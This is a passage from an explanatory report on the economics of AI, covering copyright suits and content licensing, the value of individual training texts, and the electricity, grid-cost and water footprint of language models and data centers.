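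The biggest case is still undecided. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is hearing the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft together with about a dozen similar ones, including the Authors Guild's. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November. Publishers' associations, Hollywood unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz back the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association back OpenAI. The US Justice Department also backs OpenAI, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

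A lot of money depends on the ruling. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). When a copyright owner claims fixed damages, US law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each infringed work. The minimum would total $8.1 billion if the court counted every work separately. OpenAI accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday".

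The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, told the court that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. The evidence on lost readers supports this distinction, because an answer built from a fetched page can replace a visit to that page, whereas no one reads the copies made for training.

### Europe and Britain

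The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets firms copy works for text and data mining without permission, as long as they have lawful access and the owner hasn't expressly reserved the right. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that this exception didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized and could reproduce. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they train on.

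In the same month, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model that doesn't store copies of photographs is not an infringing copy. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any of it took place in Britain, so the court didn't decide whether such training would be lawful there. For now, a developer has an incentive to train its models in a country with permissive rules and sell them elsewhere.

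A House of Lords committee wants the British government to rule out any new copyright exception for AI training. A study for the European Parliament favors a statutory license, under which developers could use any work and a regulator would set the royalties. Both proposals appear in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), which summarizes a report for the Open Markets Institute. The institute filed a brief for the plaintiffs in the OpenAI case, and Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings.

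### Who sells, and for how much

Brookings divides the licensing market into three tiers: direct deals between AI firms and well-known publishers, intermediaries that sell access on behalf of many publishers, and the many small publishers who sell almost nothing.

The parties to direct deals rarely disclose prices, but some have leaked. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would pay News Corp, the Journal's parent company, more than $250 million over five years. The Journal later reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Even the higher figure is only a little over 1% of what the Times spends on journalism, though the Times can sell the same articles to other firms. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per title for a three-year license to train models on their books.

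Some publishers hoped a deal would also bring them readers. At first, people using AI services clicked through to publishers with deals much more often than to those without. According to Brookings, this advantage had almost vanished by the end of 2025, as click-through rates from AI services fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

The Wikimedia Foundation's text is free, so its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, charges firms for fast and reliable delivery rather than for the text. A developer who subscribes has less reason to crawl the site and helps to cover the hosting costs. The volunteers who write the articles are still unpaid, though most never wanted payment.

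Brookings finds that local newspapers, regional broadcasters, indigenous and non-English media, and individual journalists are "effectively absent" from the market. A small paper has little chance of forcing a developer to negotiate, since the Times has spent over $20 million on its lawsuit and still has no ruling.

### Blocking and charging crawlers

More than a dozen intermediaries now offer publishers a way to charge without a lawsuit. They include startups such as TollBit and ProRata and large companies such as Microsoft and Cloudflare. Cloudflare can stop crawlers before they reach the many websites whose traffic it handles. In mid-2025 it began to block AI crawlers by default and opened a marketplace called pay per crawl. A website owner sets a price per page. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the price, and the crawler's operator must pay it to get the page.

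This is likely to bring in only modest income for most sites. At one cent a page, the recipe writer from the first section would have to sell a million requests to recover the $10,000 that search summaries cost her. The price also depends little on how much a developer uses the page, because a firm that pays a cent once may store the recipe and use it in thousands of answers. Some other schemes try to fix this by dividing revenue among the sources an answer draws on.

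Brookings says publishers cannot keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without also harming their visibility in search. It calls their position a double bind because AI products reduce their traffic, which pushes them toward licensing, and some of the companies responsible for the lost traffic also run the licensing systems. Independent licensing startups offer only limited protection, since most depend on venture capital and a large technology company could buy them.

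Brookings argues against pricing the pages a chatbot fetches for answers separately from those used to train it, because the chatbot couldn't make sense of fetched pages without its training. It does depend on training in this way, but that doesn't tell us how to divide the money. Publishers can still keep crawlers away from new articles, whereas developers already have copies of the text they used for training. That difference will probably affect the price of new pages, whatever publishers think they deserve.

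### What one book would earn

Each writer would get little even if an AI firm paid a generous royalty. Suppose a firm has revenue of $30 billion a year and shares 10% of it equally over the 15 trillion tokens in its training data. (These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real firm.) The pool of $3 billion then pays $0.0002 a token. At about 1.3 tokens a word, the payments would be as follows.

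| Work | Tokens | Royalty per year |
|---|---|---|
| One 800-word news article | 1,040 | $0.21 |
| One 100,000-word novel | 130,000 | $26 |
| An archive of 20 million such articles | 20.8 billion | $4.2 million |
| 482,000 such novels | 62.7 billion | $12.5 million |

The novelist would need 115 years to earn the $3,000 that Anthropic is paying for each pirated book. A newspaper with an archive as large as the Times's would collect about 0.2% of the Times's annual spending on journalism.

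Equal payment per token is crude because a carefully edited novel earns no more than the same amount of spam. If books made up 1% of the tokens and the firm paid ten times as much per token for them, the novel would earn about $239 a year. HarperCollins's offer works out at $833 a year, so at least one buyer thought books were worth far more than an equal share of a pool like this one. But no weighting can earn most writers much money, because paying more for one kind of text leaves less for the rest. Even if the firm gave up all its revenue, the novel would earn only $260 a year at the equal rate.

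### Why one more document is worth so little

Meta argued in court that individual books are worth nothing as training data. Its expert witness testified that a single book changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which was "no different from noise". Futurism's *Book Worms* reports that Meta concluded there could be no market because none of the authors' works had any economic value individually. Mark Zuckerberg has also said that creators overestimate the value of their specific content.

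Vincent (2024), in *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no...*, points out that researchers can test this claim by training a model with and without a given work and comparing the scores, a method called leave-one-out. Adding up the results for single books doesn't give the value of a whole library. If every book contributed 0.06% of a model's score, about 1,700 books would account for all of it. If each contributed nothing, a model trained on no books would be just as good, and Meta would have had little reason to download them.

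The leave-one-out value of a text can be lower than the average value because texts can substitute for one another. Suppose three newspapers report the same council vote, and a chatbot's answers about the vote earn its developer $90. Any one of the reports is enough to write the answers. If one newspaper withdraws its report, the developer still earns $90, so each report's leave-one-out value is zero. If all three withdraw, the developer loses the $90, so the average value of a report is $30.

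This leaves the newspapers with little bargaining power if they negotiate separately. When one asks for $20, another can offer the same facts for $15, and the price falls toward the cost of sending the file. If they negotiate together, they can ask for anything up to $90. Economists can divide such a sum using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Each newspaper comes first in a third of the orders, where it adds $90, and adds nothing in the rest, so each gets $30.

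Some texts have no substitute. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj tested leading models on 12,916 books, some of which appear in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers could have used for training. The models had to fill in a character's name missing from a short passage. Jia and Nagaraj used the uneven pattern of publication years in Books3 to separate the effect of being in the collection from that of being well known. Sag reports in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that GPT models did 21% to 23% better on books in Books3, and that Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model did 7% to 9% better. A small Llama model showed no detectable gain.

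The gains were larger for less popular books. A model can learn the characters in a bestseller from reviews and summaries, but for an obscure novel it may have only the book itself. So a single book can matter a good deal for questions about it but hardly affect scores on a general test. But few people ask a chatbot to name minor characters in obscure novels, so the gain isn't necessarily worth much money.

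### Bargaining as a group

Brookings thinks publishers have more power than they realize, because AI firms need a continuous supply of good text. The example of the three newspapers suggests that publishers have this power only if they act together. Vincent therefore proposes that researchers estimate the value of data for whole industries and groups of firms, and says the right group size depends on how well members can coordinate. The SPUR alliance, in which British news organizations are seeking common terms for AI firms' use of their work, is one attempt to form such a group.

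Any alliance has to prevent its members from selling separately. If two of the three newspapers hold out for $60 and the third accepts $10, the developer can get everything it needs from the third. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing on a price.

Governments can help by making firms negotiate or by setting the price themselves. Australia and Canada have passed laws to make platforms bargain with news publishers, but Meta responded to such demands by blocking news, as Vincent notes. Blocking would be harder for a chatbot whose users expect answers about current events. A statutory license would avoid holdouts and could include small publishers automatically, but publishers would lose the right to refuse. Brookings favors a version that lets publishers opt out and make their own deals.

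None of these schemes would do much for a newspaper that only a few people need. Brookings gives the example of a small-town reporter who covers a school board meeting and finds the next morning that an AI system is using the story to answer questions. If nobody else covered the meeting, the developer has no substitute for the story, which gives the paper bargaining power. But if people ask 300 questions about the meeting and each answer earns the developer a cent, the paper can't charge more than $3.

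## How much electricity do models use, and who pays for it?

AI firms pay for their electricity but take most of their text for free. The price of the electricity may leave out costs that fall on other people, such as pollution from power plants and a share of the bill for new power lines. Published figures for the models' electricity use range from the equivalent of a few seconds of television per question to more than a tenth of a country's supply, but they can all be right because they measure different things.

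### What one answer uses

The best measurement of a single answer comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power that the company's computers drew while serving its Gemini assistant and divided it by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds. (A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour.)

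The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06. Machines waiting for work used 0.02, and cooling and power conversion together used another 0.02. If Google had counted only the chips, and only in its most efficient data centers, the figure would have been 0.10. Choices like these explain much of the disagreement between published estimates.

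Google's figure leaves out training, data storage, outside networks and the user's own device. It is also an unusual median, because Google ranks the models behind its assistant by average energy per prompt, then reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. A minority of energy-intensive prompts can therefore account for most of the electricity without affecting the result. If 90 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and ten use 10, the median is still 0.24, but the mean is about 1.2. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because it describes a typical prompt better, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the total.

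Other estimates for ordinary chat are close to Google's. In *TokWatt* (2026), Bahi collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The five for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini or for a typical large model range from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours. One of these is 0.34, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave without explaining what it covered. The often repeated figure of 3 watt-hours dates from 2023 and is based on early analysts' assumptions.

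### Reasoning and agents

A model does a round of computing for every token it produces, so long answers use more energy than short ones. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps that users may never see. In an example from *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 produced 378 tokens on a task, while its reasoning version produced 6,780 on the same task. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that, on recent Nvidia chips, extended thinking increased the number of tokens by 21% to 75% but changed the energy per token by less than 1%. Nearly all the extra energy therefore came from the extra tokens.

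Agents use far more, because they call a model many times to complete one task. The table gives Bahi's typical values.

| Task | Watt-hours | Range | Equivalent in short chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 |
| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 6,300 |

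*AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, which is at the top of the range for reasoning.

An agent's energy use comes largely from rereading. Each call to the model includes the instructions, files and results so far, and the provider stores some earlier calculations so that rereading takes less computation. Bahi quotes one analyst's estimates of 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens written, 390 per million new tokens read and 39 per million tokens reread from storage. If an agent makes 40 calls and rereads 50,000 tokens each time, it rereads 2 million tokens, which uses 78 watt-hours. Reading 80,000 new tokens adds 31 watt-hours and writing 20,000 adds 39, for a total of 148.

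The figure for rereading is a guess, since no provider discloses it. Another analyst puts it between 1% and 25% of the energy for new reading, which would put the example's total between 78 and 265. The agent figures also come from only two people's usage logs. In the measurements on Nvidia chips, a single agent working step by step used 63 times as much energy per token written as a fully loaded server, partly because the chips sat idle while the agent used its tools. A commercial service can fill those gaps with other customers' requests, so the difference there is probably much smaller.

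### Training

*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites a figure of 7,200 megawatt-hours for training GPT-4. It compares this with 750 megawatt-hours a day for answering 2.5 billion prompts at 0.3 watt-hours each, so ten days of use take more electricity than training. Spread over a year of prompts at that rate, training would add 0.008 watt-hours, or about 3%, to each prompt.

This understates the energy used for training. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and developers have since trained much larger models. The figure also covers only one run, without the experiments and failed attempts around it. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that training took about 35% of the power used by AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030. At 35%, training uses more than half as much energy as producing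 answers. Google's older figures are similar, with about three-fifths of its machine learning energy going to inference, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

### Cooling and idle machines

Data center operators measure their overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. With no overhead, PUE would be 1. Google's average is 1.09, so for every 100 kilowatt-hours its computers use, cooling, power conversion and other overhead use another 9. Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024 and 1.45 for all US data centers. The average for AI facilities is lower largely because many cool their chips with liquid.

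PUE counts all electricity that reaches a computer as useful, so a data center with a low PUE can still waste a lot. Suppose computers use 100 units and overhead takes 10, for a PUE of 1.10. The operator then installs chips that do the same work with 50 units, and overhead falls to 8. Total use drops from 110 units to 58, but the PUE worsens to 1.16.

The electricity that idle computers use also counts as useful. Firms need enough machines for the busiest hour, so many are mostly idle at other times. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers answering users will run at an average of 20% of their capacity by 2030, and that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. A server that draws 10 kilowatts at full load would then average 2 kilowatts for work and 1.6 for idling, so idling would take 44% of its electricity. Google measured that share at only 10%. Either Google manages its machines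 unusually well or the assumptions are too pessimistic. Raising both assumptions to 30% adds about a fifth to the laboratory's forecast of electricity use by all US data centers.

### From one answer to the grid

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world consumed, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

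| Region and source | Latest estimate | Share of all electricity | Forecast for 2030 | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World (IEA) | 485 TWh (2025) | 1.7% | 950 TWh | About 3% |
| United States (Smith and colleagues) | 192 TWh (2024) | 4.7% | 649 TWh | 11.8% |

The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the United States would use over two-thirds of the world's data center electricity in 2030. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA's 2025 forecast for US data centers was only about 430 terawatt-hours. Their own forecast ranges from 521 to 843, depending mainly on how many chips firms install, how long the chips last and how heavily firms use them.

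These totals include electricity for email, video streaming, online shops and company databases. The consulting firm Gartner, whose figures Bahi cites, expects AI servers to use about 175 terawatt-hours in 2026, or 31% of the worldwide total of 565. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of the US total by 2030, not counting the electricity needed to cool them. AI servers also run programs that recommend videos or choose advertisements, so language models use less than these shares.

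Ordinary chat is a tiny part of any of these totals. At 0.3 watt-hours each, 2.5 billion daily prompts use 750 megawatt-hours a day, or about 0.27 terawatt-hours a year. That is 0.06% of what all data centers used in 2025 and 0.16% of Gartner's figure for AI servers. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year.

Total electricity use rises quickly with heavier tasks. The first row of the next table approximates real use, and the volumes in the other rows are invented for comparison.

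| Use | Number per day | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts at 0.3 Wh | 2.5 billion | 0.27 TWh |
| Reasoning answers at 4.7 Wh | 2.5 billion | 4.3 TWh |
| Agent tasks at 150 Wh | 100 million | 5.5 TWh |
| Developer-days with coding agents at 2,150 Wh | 10 million | 7.8 TWh |

About 350,000 developers using coding agents all day would consume as much electricity as the 2.5 billion chat prompts. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day to agents, the agents would consume nearly as much electricity as all data centers in 2026.

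The four rows combined come to about 18 terawatt-hours, a tenth of Gartner's figure for AI servers. Training, idle machines, video and AI other than language models account for much of the remainder, but the firms don't publish enough to divide it up. People who cite the energy of one prompt to show that AI uses almost nothing are therefore describing the part of the business that uses the least electricity. Citing the total for all data centers to show how much a chatbot uses is equally misleading.

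### Does efficiency keep up with demand?

Defenders of AI firms say the problem will shrink because each task needs less and less energy. The energy needed for a given task is indeed falling very fast, by a factor of ten or more a year according to the IEA. Google reported that its median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year before, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. Better models account for a factor of 23 and fuller use of machines for 1.4. Some of the factor of 23 comes from using smaller models. Because of how Google calculates its median, moving the typical user to a smaller model can reduce the figure dramatically even if demanding users continue as before.

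Total electricity use has still risen. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, electricity use grew by 50% at AI-focused data centers in 2025 and by 17% at all data centers, compared with 3% for global electricity demand. Over roughly the same year, the big model providers reported that their active users tripled. If those users are representative, electricity per user halved (1.5 divided by 3). Since each task used a tenth of the energy, the average user must have gotten about five times as much work out of the models. This calculation is rough because AI-focused data centers also train models.

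Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the United States, where demand for computing has grown faster than the energy efficiency of chips. They estimate that data center electricity use rose by 14% in 2024 and project increases of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. For much of the previous two decades, efficiency had roughly kept pace with demand.

Critics attribute the growth to the rebound effect, in which people use more of a resource because greater efficiency has made it cheaper to use. Rising totals don't prove this, because people might have used more anyway. Suppose a model used 10 watt-hours per task and ran 100 tasks a day, or 1,000 watt-hours a day. It now uses 1 watt-hour per task and runs 1,500 tasks a day, or 1,500 watt-hours. If people would have run 200 tasks a day without the improvement, they would have used 2,000 watt-hours, so efficiency saved 500. If they would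 have stayed at 100 tasks, efficiency added 500.

Some rebound is very likely, because the same improvements reduce the chip time each task needs, which lowers the price of AI. Few people would let an agent reread millions of tokens at 2024 prices. But people also use the models more because the models have become better. The cause makes little difference to people who share a grid with a data center, because their power plants have to meet the total demand, which has so far risen despite the gains in efficiency.

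AI may also save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if firms and governments remove barriers such as a lack of digital skills. That is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030. Many of the savings would come from software that controls factories and equipment, so the estimate is weak evidence on whether a chatbot saves as much energy as it uses.

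### Carbon and local air

A data center's emissions depend on which power plants supply it. Google estimates that its median prompt causes 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent in emissions, after taking credit for the clean electricity it buys. About 0.02 grams come from the prompt's 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, and 0.01 from making the chips. The electricity figure uses Google's 2024 rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which deducts its clean electricity purchases. Without that deduction, the average grid supplying its data centers emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would raise the emissions from the prompt's electricity to about 0.08 grams. Whether Google deserves the credit depends on whether its purchases led someone to build clean power plants that would not otherwise exist.

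The IEA expects emissions from data centers to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. These emissions are an external cost unless the operator or the power plant pays for them through a carbon tax or permits. The harm they cause is spread across people worldwide, including those who will never use a language model.

On-site gas turbines at data centers harm people nearby. US developers are planning more of them because a grid connection can take years. The IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. About a fifth of the US projects the IEA tracks have begun clearing land or building. Without the grid as a backup, a developer has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center needs.

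Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Filters and catalysts can remove much of this, so the harm depends on the equipment, the permits and how near people live. People living beside the turbines breathe the exhaust even if their own electricity comes from a wind farm. This harm fits the definition of an external cost better than almost anything else in the dispute over AI, but neither the IEA's forecast nor its project count includes an estimate of the damage to health.

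### How a data center changes its neighbors' bills

A data center can make its neighbors' electricity cheaper or more expensive. Fuel and other running costs rise with every kilowatt-hour a utility sells, but the costs of power plants, long-distance lines and local wires are mostly fixed, and the utility spreads them over its sales.

Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its fixed costs are $600 million a year, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and its running costs are 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then buys another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The table shows the effect on a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

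| Case | Fixed cost per kWh | Running cost per kWh | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 6.0¢ | 4.0¢ | $1,000 |
| Existing plants and lines have room | 4.8¢ | 4.2¢ | $900 |
| Utility spends $400 million a year on new plants and lines, and all customers share it | 8.0¢ | 4.5¢ | $1,250 |
| Data center pays the $400 million, but nothing toward the old equipment | 6.0¢ | 4.5¢ | $1,050 |

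In the second row, the data center helps pay for equipment that the household was already paying for. In the third, the new equipment costs 16 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center buys, far above the old average of 6 cents. In the last row, the data center pays for everything built for it, but the household still loses $50. Grid operators run the cheapest plants first, and in a wholesale market the most expensive plant they need generally sets the price for all the others. Extra demand brings a more expensive plant into use, which raises the price for every buyer.

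Capacity auctions work the same way. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, pays power plants in advance to be available at times of peak demand. Suppose its customers need 100 gigawatts and the auction price is $50 a kilowatt, so they pay $5 billion. Data centers then add 5 gigawatts, and the owner of the last plant needed to meet demand bids $100 a kilowatt, which becomes the price for everyone. The data centers pay $0.5 billion, but the other customers now pay $10 billion, twice as much as before for the same 100 gigawatts.

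### What studies of bills have found

Studies of past prices mostly find that data centers haven't raised household bills and may have lowered them. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, capacity grew by 160% in the average customer's state. By their estimate, this growth made rates about 6% lower than they would have been, though bills still went up.

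Data center developers may prefer states where they expect cheap power, so a simple comparison of states could make low prices look like an effect of data centers when they were a cause. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, which today's electricity prices can't have influenced, to predict where data centers would be built. This method fails if highways affect electricity prices in some other way, and they may well do so, because they also attract warehouses and factories, whose electricity purchases spread fixed costs just as a data center's do. The study adjusts for population and economic output, but not for electricity sales to other businesses. Highway length was also a fairly weak predictor of data center locations, although the result passed a test designed for that problem. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI,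 a research institute funded largely by electricity companies.

Other evidence mostly supports this. According to the American Public Power Association, a Lawrence Berkeley study found that real electricity prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew most, and generally rose where demand shrank. The consultancy E3 found no sign that households in Virginia, the world's largest data center market, had been subsidizing data centers. But E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that the pattern of falling prices doesn't hold in PJM's region. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found that rates rose slightly, on average, in a group of US counties after their first data center arrived.

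With supply short in PJM, its capacity price reached a record in the auction for 2025–26. E3 attributes about half of the increase to growing demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to changes in the auction's rules, retiring power plants and other limits on supply. Household bills rose by a much smaller percentage than the auction price because capacity is only one part of the bill.

The most detailed forecast of higher bills, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), models what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 data center projects announced there, with a combined capacity of 38.9 gigawatts. With 2023's weather, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour between May and October, or $16.40 more a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The increase ranged from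 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour depending on which year's weather was used.

About 68% of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and 32% from new transmission lines. The higher wholesale prices are mostly a market loss, like the recipe writer's loss to a rival cook, because the money goes to the owners of power plants. The charge for new lines is closer to an external cost. The household can't avoid either charge because it needs electricity.

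Developers probably won't build every announced project, but building fewer would reduce the increase less than proportionally. With a quarter of the announced capacity, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it.

Zhou and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Watten and colleagues. The United States added 21.3 gigawatts of data center capacity in the ten years to 2024, much of it on grids with spare capacity, whereas the projects announced in Texas alone total nearly twice that and would come online within a few years. Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse their result. Up to 2024, therefore, the average household was probably not a host that lost money on its electricity bill. It has since begun to look like one in PJM's region, and the same may happen in Texas.

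### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to build data centers where the grid can best handle them. Zhou and colleagues compared adding 5 gigawatts of demand at different points on the Texas grid without any new equipment. At Houston the shortfall was 34.5 gigawatt-hours a season, but at Childress, in the north of the state, it was about 540 times as large. Letting planners add transmission lines as well as power plants and batteries reduced the yearly investment needed for all 371 projects from $16.7 billion to $4.5 billion. Allowing gas plants beside the data centers cut the household increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, but it would also expose people living nearby to the plants' exhaust.

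Regulators can also set special tariffs for very large customers. These typically require a data center to pay for its own connection and to pay a minimum amount each month for years, however little electricity it uses. The minimum matters because data centers fill up slowly and often ask for larger connections than they need. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on equipment for a data center that ends up using half of what it requested. If the data center pays only for what it uses, other customers pay the remaining $50 million. With a minimum charge of 80%, they pay $20 million.

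Cost-sharing rules made a noticeable difference in the Texas model. When Zhou and colleagues left data centers out of the group that pays for transmission, the household increase rose from 1.64 to 1.87 cents. But even a tariff that makes data centers pay for all their lines does not change the larger wholesale effect.

A flexible connection can also reduce that effect. The data center gets its connection sooner and in return agrees to use less electricity, or switch to its own batteries or generators, when the grid is short of power. In the capacity auction described above, data centers that could switch off at peak demand wouldn't add 5 gigawatts to the peak, so the price would stay at $50. The IEA recommends both flexible connections and tariffs that share costs fairly. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed the White House's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge".

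On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centers and opposed the centers in all but one, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, enough for roughly 20,000 American homes, and five more banned all data centers. A Wisconsin community voted to require voters' approval for any development costing over $450 million. Some of the measures were only advisory.

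Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception: people there voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large developments. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the mayor, who opposed the reviews, said the vote wasn't simply about data centers. The measure wouldn't have affected the large data center the town had already approved.

In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The bans deal with pollution better than with costs. A town that refuses a data center keeps its noise and turbines away, though it gives up property taxes and some jobs. The town is in a much stronger position than a recipe site that blocks a crawler, because a data center needs a physical site. But Ohio belongs to PJM's grid, so if the developer builds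 in the next county, the town's residents will still pay the higher capacity price.

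## How much water do models use, and where does it matter?

Water shortages are local because utilities can rarely afford to move water far. They affect the people who share a river or a water main with a data center or its power station. Electricity costs can spread further, so a town that turns away a data center may still pay for it through a shared power grid. Each answer uses very little water and the national total is modest, but a town can still run short in summer.

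### Withdrawing water and consuming it

A power station withdraws water from a river, lake or aquifer and consumes only the part it doesn't return, most of which evaporates. In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) give US averages of 43.8 liters withdrawn and 3.1 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour generated. They project that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters in 2027, about half as much as the United Kingdom does, but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion. Treating the withdrawal figure as consumption would overstate the loss about elevenfold.

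AI uses water in three places. At the data center, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips without any loss of water, but the heat then has to leave the building. Many operators remove it with cooling towers, which evaporate water. Minerals build up in the water that remains, so the operator drains it after three to ten cycles and adds fresh water, usually of drinking quality. About 80% of the water a tower takes in evaporates.

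Power stations also use water for cooling, and reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose it through evaporation. Chip factories need ultrapure water to make silicon wafers, but they publish little about how much they use. James (2026), in *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones*, reports an analysis in which data center cooling accounts for only about 4% of AI's water footprint, and chip factories and power generation make up the rest.

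### The water behind one answer

Li and colleagues estimate the water consumed by cooling and power generation with a short formula:

water = computer energy × (on-site liters per kWh + PUE × liters per kWh of grid power)

PUE, the measure of a data center's electricity overhead, applies only to the second term, because the power station also has to power the cooling equipment.

Suppose an answer takes 0.3 watt-hours of computing, cooling consumes 1 liter of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, PUE is 1.2, and the grid consumes 3 liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The answer then consumes 0.0003 × (1 + 1.2 × 3) = 0.00138 liters, or about 1.4 milliliters, a little over a quarter of a teaspoon. More than three-quarters of that water evaporates at power stations.

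Published figures are both lower and higher than this.

| Estimate | Computer energy | What it counts | Water consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's median Gemini prompt | 0.22 Wh | Cooling | 0.26 mL |
| The same prompt at the US average for power stations | 0.22 Wh | Cooling and power stations | About 1 mL |
| GPT-3 response, US average | 4 Wh | Cooling and power stations | 16.9 mL |
| GPT-3 response, Washington State | 4 Wh | Cooling and power stations | 47.5 mL |

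Elsworth and colleagues calculated Google's figure by subtracting 0.02 watt-hours for overhead from the 0.24 watt-hours per prompt and multiplying the rest by 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour. This excludes water used at power stations. The older claim that a chatbot "drinks" a bottle of water comes from Li and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-3 consumed 500 milliliters for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses. At the US average, each response consumed 16.9 milliliters, or one bottle for about 30 responses, and 14.7 of those milliliters evaporated at power stations.

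Google compares its 0.26 milliliters with the top of that range, 50 milliliters, which makes its assistant appear to use almost 200 times less water. If we count only cooling water for both, GPT-3 uses 2.2 milliliters, about eight times as much as Google's assistant. GPT-3's higher energy use accounts for all of this eightfold difference.

Washington's figure is so high because Li and colleagues count evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Attributing that water to a chatbot is questionable, since a reservoir would lose about as much if nobody sent a prompt.

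Heavier tasks use more water. At the rates in the worked example, a coding agent's task that uses 150 watt-hours consumes about 0.7 liters, and a developer's full day with such agents consumes about 10 liters. Masley, in *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, puts the average American's total water consumption at 422 gallons a day, or about 1,600 liters, most of it for growing food. The developer's day with agents adds less than 1% to that total.

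### The water needs of 1.3 billion people

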